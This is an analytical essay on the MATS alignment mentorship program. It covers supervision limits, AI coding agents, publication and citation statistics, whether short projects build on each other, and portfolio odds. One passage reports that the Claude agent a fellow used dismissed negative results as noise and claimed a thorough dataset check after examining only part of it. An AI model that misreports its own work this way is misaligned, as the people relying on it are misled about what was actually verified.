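The comparison with a theorist's stream is loose. A biology laboratory usually has postdoctoral researchers and older doctoral students who stay for years and teach the newcomers. In a mentorship program, most fellows arrive on the same day and leave about three months later, although the extension phase keeps some of them longer. Nearly every question therefore goes to the mentor, which should make returns fall faster in a stream than in a laboratory. But MATS handles hiring, the budget and much of the administration, which take up a lot of a laboratory leader's time.

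The bigger difference is in what counts as output. A laboratory leader can have ten productive projects that share little more than a set of techniques, but a theorist testing a theory needs results that bear on the same few claims, and somebody has to compare them. Ten papers from ten fellows in one summer would score very well on the measures in the British study, even if nobody had time to work out whether the results agreed.

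### What do AI agents change?

AI agents can now write the code for many experiments, run them and plot the results. This could make fellows much faster, or let a theorist do without some of them. The early-2026 fellow used Anthropic's Claude for all coding and settled on running two agents at a time on separate experiments, sometimes adding one or two more for small tasks such as making graphs. When the fellow tried to run four full experiments at once, all four had critical flaws in their logic, because the fellow couldn't keep them all in mind well enough to supervise the agents.

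So the fellow ran into the same problem as a mentor with too many fellows, but with even fewer to supervise. Some of the errors were hard to see. When the fellow asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude often put the behavior's name in the file name that the supposedly blind reviewer saw. It also dismissed negative results as noise, and reported that it had checked a dataset thoroughly after looking at a small part of it. A mentor who sees only the slides at the weekly update is unlikely to catch these mistakes, so the fellow has to.

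The fellow used Claude Opus 4.6 and later 4.7, and newer models may well need less checking. But a study with a later model also found that agents were better at engineering than at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they fit the division of labor in a theorist's stream, where writing and running the code is the easiest part to hand over.

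Faster experiments might not lead to more finished projects. Suppose a theorist can spend 6 hours a week on supervision for 10 weeks, and each project takes a fellow 10 weeks and needs 10 hours of the theorist's judgment. The theorist has 60 hours, which is enough for six projects. Now suppose agents speed up the experiments so that a project takes five weeks. If it still needs 10 hours of judgment, it takes up 2 hours of the theorist's week instead of 1, so the theorist can supervise only three projects at a time, which is still six over the 10 weeks.

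Agents would let a theorist supervise more projects if they also reduced the judgment each project needs. If fellows used the time they saved to rerun experiments, rule out bugs and test other explanations before each meeting, a project might need only 5 hours from the theorist, and 12 projects would fit into the same 60 hours. But if they used it to produce more results, the theorist would have more to sort through. The early-2026 fellow sometimes learned at the Thursday update that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. With faster agents, a fellow could do far more work like this between one Thursday and the next, though it would take less of the fellow's own time.

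Experiments that take little work could still help a theorist who hasn't decided what to test. In early 2026, Turner and Cloud's fellows spent about 5 of their 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small trials before they chose a project, while most other streams apparently took two weeks at most. Agents reduce the work this exploration takes. A theorist could also use them directly to check an idea that wouldn't justify a fellow spending a summer on it.

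### Would ten times as many fellows help?

One theorist probably can't supervise many projects while the theory still needs conceptual work. If Turner and Cloud had 60 fellows instead of six, individual meetings would take each mentor 45 hours a week. Meeting the fellows in 15 teams of four, for an hour per team, would reduce that to 15 hours. A mentor could manage this by doing little else, but would then have much less time to develop the theory the teams were meant to test.

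The fellows would also need 15 projects worth doing. Simplex could perhaps find that many by applying its formula and regression to new data sources. Shard theory couldn't provide 15 projects that test the theory, because it still lacks a usable definition of a shard. Sixty people running experiments wouldn't produce a definition unless someone took the time to write one. More fellows could propose definitions, but the theorist would have to read and compare them all.

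In winter 2023–24, many fewer mentors said that MATS had helped their own research agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who expected more than was possible in 10 weeks. With a larger group, those mentors would have less time for each project in the same 10 weeks.

A theorist with money for 60 short fellowships would probably do better to keep two or three good fellows for several years. Once the fellows could tell for themselves whether a surprising result came from the theory or the sampler, each could lead a team, and the theorist would need to see only the results they disagreed about.

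## Are the projects too shallow and scattered to add up?

A few fellows who stayed for years could correct a bad experiment and build on a good one. Most fellows stay for between three months and a year, and critics doubt that projects of that length add up to much. They make three different charges, and each needs its own evidence:

- A project is shallow if its result comes from one small model, or looks good only next to weak alternatives. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment on other models and against the best simple method.
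- Projects are scattered if nobody can compare or combine their results. A clear sign is two studies of the same question that could disagree without anyone noticing.
- A project is abandoned if nobody uses or checks it after the fellow leaves. This takes a year or two to find out.

Shallowness and scatter are separate criticisms, because researchers can abandon a careful study of a large model, and many can build on a shallow study.

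### Who makes these charges?

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Roman Leventov, who had spent ten years as a software engineer, complained that much of the alignment research posted on the forum LessWrong "doesn't stack". In his view, the researchers built long arguments on intuition instead of established scientific theories. He thought independent researchers needed to be unusually good at philosophy of science, because the field had no agreed paradigm and they usually couldn't iterate on experiments as AI companies do. University students are supposed to absorb this skill from their advisers over several years, but MATS fellows have only months. He therefore asked MATS for seminars on scientific method and research strategy.

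Leventov mainly criticized philosophical writing, not short experiments, and he wanted more experiments that test a particular theory of how networks work. He thought people who study networks by hand should choose these experiments instead of assuming that every open problem is worth solving eventually. Simplex's fellows do roughly this, so his letter partly supports turning theories into experiments, as long as the theories make predictions.

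One commenter replied that engineering teaches people to think concretely, and that quick experiments make it harder to be wrong. A MATS organizer answered that the program had already run several workshops on research strategy the previous winter, and Leventov accepted that it was doing most of what he wanted. They still disagreed about breadth. Leventov thought the field could support only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, while the organizer saw some chance that it would need radically new ones.

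Other critics object to the pace. In the discussion of John Wentworth's essay on the field, a commenter who had quit alignment research asked for more support for "slow work", which can seem to get nowhere for a long time while its small failures add up to something. The commenter had burned out from trying to get things done without thinking about where they were heading, and wanted funders to bet on people instead of projects. Another commenter thought almost all junior researchers chase papers for longer than they should. One good paper helps them get their next position, but a hard problem takes a deep understanding that they might not need for a problem small enough to finish during MATS.

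Scholars are under pressure to publish. Rocket and colleagues found that at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

### How much have fellows published?

In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS claimed more than 200 publications and 12,300 citations from 527 alumni. That is about 62 citations per publication, which would be a respectable average in most fields, but a few highly cited papers can produce a high average even if most of the rest are rarely cited.

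An earlier announcement gives some idea of how uneven the citations are. For summer 2026, MATS reported 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 papers had at least 37 citations each and the other 113 or so had at most 37. The average was about 49, so at least three-quarters of the papers were below average.

Citations have also grown faster than the number of papers. When MATS recruited for the previous cohort, it counted 115 papers and 5,200 citations. Since then, papers have risen by about 75% and citations by about 135%. New papers rarely collect citations that quickly, so most of the increase probably went to older papers, unless MATS changed how it counts. But a citation can be critical, since a paper that shows a method performing badly still cites the work that introduced it.

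A 2024 MATS survey covers more ordinary output. Of the 72 alumni of its first four programs who responded, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common form was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. No reviewer has to approve a post or ask for a better baseline, though a post can still contain excellent research. The first reports on activation steering were posts.

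The 72 who answered were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. If none of the others had published, the true share would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. The true share is probably below 68%, because people with something to report are more likely to answer.

A later survey shows how large this bias can be. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Six came from people whose last MATS program was the main phase of winter 2023–24, and all six reported a publication. But only 14 of 26 people in the same group had published anything, according to *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of its own record of alumni publications.

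### How much of this is due to the program?

In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but the survey report combines these two very different answers. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better. Alumni are also guessing what would have happened without the program, and 30% of them would have taken part without any stipend. People with that much commitment might well have found another way to do the research.

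The analysis of publications gives another reason for caution. For four cohorts, MATS tried to predict from application data alone which fellows would publish. The predictions scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups it used to make them. Still, they suggest that some fellows were already likely to publish when they applied. In the two most recent of these cohorts, the best single predictor was the applicant's prior publication record.

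It would help to compare the applicants MATS accepts with those on its waiting list. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants, according to MATS (2026). The waitlisted applicants were presumably almost as strong as those accepted. MATS could look up what both groups had published two years later, without a survey. With groups of this size, only a gap of at least roughly 15 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect a smaller effect.

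Publications may also be the wrong thing to count. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a post about the program's struggle for funding, one participant argued that the number of papers is a poor measure of a program's effectiveness. The commenter was more impressed that former participants now make up a significant part of the field. That is a reasonable way to judge a training program, but it doesn't show that the projects add up, because a project can teach a fellow a great deal and still be useless to everyone else.

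### What happened to nine projects?

Program-wide totals can't show whether anyone built on a particular result, so one has to follow individual projects. A sample from MATS's research page would contain too many successes, because MATS says the page "highlights" fellows' work.

The table below uses a different rule. It includes the six most recent posts, dated July 2024 to November 2025, on The Pond's *mats program* page, where Alex Turner lists his stream's work, whether or not the projects succeeded. It also includes three Simplex papers that a MATS fellow co-wrote. Timaeus has no entry because none of its five main papers credits MATS. A preprint is a paper that researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

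| Project | Where it appeared | Follow-up by the same team | Independent test or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 "write code" vectors (2024) | Blog post | None identified | None identified |
| Deep causal transcoding (2024) | Blog post | None identified | None identified |
| Gradient routing (2024) | Preprint | A post on interpretable latent spaces | A SPAR project and an independent researcher |
| Interpretable latent spaces (2024) | Blog post | None identified | None identified |
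| Distillation and unlearning (2025) | NeurIPS, spotlight | None identified | None identified |
| Output supervision (2025) | Preprint | None identified | None identified |
| Belief geometry (2024) | NeurIPS | Several Simplex studies | Farrugia-Roberts's longer training runs |
| Constrained belief updates (2025) | ICML | None identified | None identified |
| Rank-1 LoRAs (2025) | Preprint | None identified | None identified |

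Three of the nine projects appeared at a major conference, but only gradient routing and belief geometry have had both a follow-up by the same team and some use by others. The other seven look abandoned so far, but some probably aren't, since unpublished follow-ups wouldn't appear here and four of the nine are from 2025. The sample also leaves out activation steering, which began before July 2024 and which several outside groups have tested. MATS calls steering vectors "a small research subfield", and including them would make Turner's stream look considerably better.

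Using a method is also different from checking it. Matthew Clarke, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, worked at SPAR on using Cloud and colleagues' method against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. Success there would be encouraging but wouldn't confirm the original measurements. Farrugia-Roberts's experiment is closer to a check, because it repeated the 2024 test with much longer training and found a small departure from the theory.

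Gradient routing and belief geometry each gave later researchers a procedure they could apply to their own networks, which may explain why other people took them up. The post about 800 vectors reported a surprising fact, which gives the next fellow less to work with. The unlearning paper is an exception because it also offered a reusable method, but it appeared only in June 2025.

### Shallow, or just small?

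Most of these projects used small models. The gradient routing study and the unlearning project used models with at most about two billion parameters, and Simplex's 2024 transformers were tiny. Jake Ward's project, a tiny add-on for a 32-billion-parameter model, used by far the largest model and has the least to do with its mentors' theory.

This comes partly from testing theories, since Simplex can make exact predictions only for simple artificial data. Small models work well for testing a theory that makes precise predictions about them, but using them is a weakness when drawing conclusions about the large models that companies deploy, which are the subject of most claims about AI safety.

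The complaint about weak baselines fits early work on steering, which prompting later beat easily in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but it doesn't fit the unlearning or gradient routing projects. The unlearning team compared its method with retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, which is about as strong a baseline as possible. The gradient routing team also compared its method with data filtering, and reported where filtering did better. Both teams had a standard method to beat, whereas the first people to steer a language model with two prompts had few established results to compare with.

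### Can the results be combined?

MATS spreads its fellows widely on purpose. According to its *Summer 2023* page, 60 fellows and 15 mentors worked in 12 research areas that summer, or about five fellows per area. The following winter's mentors represented 10 research agendas. This is fine if the areas are separate, since a study of cooperation between AI systems, for example, isn't expected to agree or disagree with one about steering vectors.

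It's more worrying when results from a single stream can't be compared. Turner's fellows in two successive cohorts worked on removing dangerous biological knowledge from models. The gradient routing and unlearning teams each report that their method made the knowledge harder to recover. But they used different models and tried to restore the knowledge in different ways, so their figures can't show which method works better.

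A mentor could prevent this by asking each cohort to include one common test, for instance with the same model and the same number of retraining steps. The test would take the fellows perhaps only a few days, and they could still run whatever other experiments suited their method. The next cohort would have a result to improve on.

Simplex has done better here because its projects share a regression and often a data source. Farrugia-Roberts could find a small error in the theory only because the new experiment used the same data source as the old one.

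### Does the extension phase help?

MATS responds most directly to the criticism that projects are too short with its extension phase. Fellows who continued in 2024 told MATS that they had only started to build momentum during the 10-week program and were far from publishable results. They used the extra four months to finish experiments and write papers. About 75% published something, whether a paper, a blog post or only code.

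MATS is less clear about how many scholars had work pass peer review. In one place it says 57% of the whole cohort, and in another it says 57% of those who published, which would be 43% of the cohort. The figures also come from surveys that at most 18 of the 36 scholars answered. A third of respondents said their output fell below their own expectations, a third said it met them, and a third said it exceeded them.

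Across four cohorts, from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 134 of the 179 alumni who continued into an extension have published (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who did only the main program (59%). Citations differ less, with those who continued averaging only 10% to 15% more in the two oldest cohorts. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement to get an extension, so those who continued probably had the most promising projects. Some of the gap would exist even if the extra months made no difference.

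The extension gives a fellow time to try a second model or a stronger baseline, so it should make projects less shallow. It does much less to reduce scatter. MATS describes a case it didn't prevent, in which some new scholars set out to extend a former scholar's research without having been in contact with that scholar. MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. It considers such introductions feasible when one research manager has followed both projects, but difficult across a whole cohort. It has suggested tracking current and past projects in more detail.

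Some fellows share this worry. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had about 10 project ideas and wanted to start with the ones that connected to other people's work, rather than publish a write-up that collected some votes on LessWrong and then "slipped into oblivion".

### Do people carry the work forward?

A mentor who returns every year can remember what earlier fellows found, even if nobody wrote it down. In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, Turner and Cloud present their stream as a continuing team and follow the careers of its former members. Cloud is the best example of continuity, since he led the gradient routing project as a fellow and then stayed as a mentor. Lisa Thiergart's career is more typical. She was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23 and co-authored the GPT-2 steering paper. She has stayed in the field but moved away from steering, first leading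 research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now serving as a senior director at the SL5 Task Force.

Ideas can also move between streams. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, two MATS fellows, Chalnev and Siu, worked with their mentor, Arthur Conmy, on a weakness of Nina Panickssery's method. It's hard to know in advance what a steering vector will change besides the behavior it targets. They measured these side effects with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Conmy runs a different stream from those of Turner and Evan Hubinger, where the earlier steering work took place. Short projects are supposed to add up in this way, with one fellow building a method and others finding out where it goes wrong and trying to fix it.

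Founding an organization may be the most reliable way to keep a project alive. MATS says that its alumni have started more than 30 initiatives, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page, and a respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. MATS also lists Simplex and Timaeus among the start-ups that its alumni co-founded.

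The project with the most follow-up in the table is the one whose researchers founded Simplex and could continue it for years. Organizations also have staff who remember why an earlier experiment failed. But only about 10% of alumni have co-founded an organization, and a new organization usually pursues its founder's agenda, which doesn't help a fellow's project on someone else's theory.

### Is it enough for a few projects to succeed?

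MATS doesn't expect every project to matter. Rocket and colleagues describe its aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might help even if some agendas fail. An organizer at MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort account for most of its impact. If so, a cohort would normally produce many forgotten projects and a few important ones. MATS also can't reliably predict who the top scholars will be, since application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows.

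The arithmetic looks good at first. Suppose a program runs 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of an important success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Now suppose that all 20 projects depend on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 5% chance as before, and if it is wrong, they all fail. The chance of at least one success is then

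0.5 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 32%

Part of this drop comes from each project's lower chance of success, which is now only 2.5% overall. Twenty independent projects with that chance would produce at least one success 40% of the time. The rest of the drop, from 40% to 32%, comes from basing every project on the same theory. With 40 projects on the theory, the chance rises to 44%, but no number of projects can raise it above 50%.

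Spreading the 20 projects over two unrelated theories, each with a 50% chance of being right, gives 36%. This is only slightly better than 32%, so choosing good theories matters more here than having more of them.

Streams differ in how much their projects depend on the theory behind them. Gradient routing and steering can work even if shard theory is false, so the projects in Turner's stream are closer to independent bets. This makes them safer as bets but poor tests of shard theory. Simplex's experiments depend more on a single idea.

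The calculation is too pessimistic about tests because it counts only positive results. An experiment that clearly refutes a theory is also a success, since it stops people from wasting more summers on it. But the calculation also assumes that someone notices each success and builds on it. If that happens only half the time, the 64% for independent projects falls to 40%.

A portfolio also suits some aims better than others. A useful method from one project is valuable even if the other 19 produce nothing, but a conclusion about how goals form in AI systems might need several results that agree. If it needs three particular projects to succeed, and each independently has a 50% chance, the chance of reaching the conclusion is one in eight.

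A theorist may do better to test the theory before most fellows start work on it. Suppose one fellow can find out in the first round whether the theory is right, while the other 19 wait. If it is right, those 19 all work on it. Otherwise, they move to another theory with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of at least one success rises to about 47%, compared with 32% when all 20 start immediately. But this delays most of the work by one cohort, which matters a great deal to people who expect powerful AI within a few years. The plan also requires a test that could show whether the theory is right, which shard theory still lacks.
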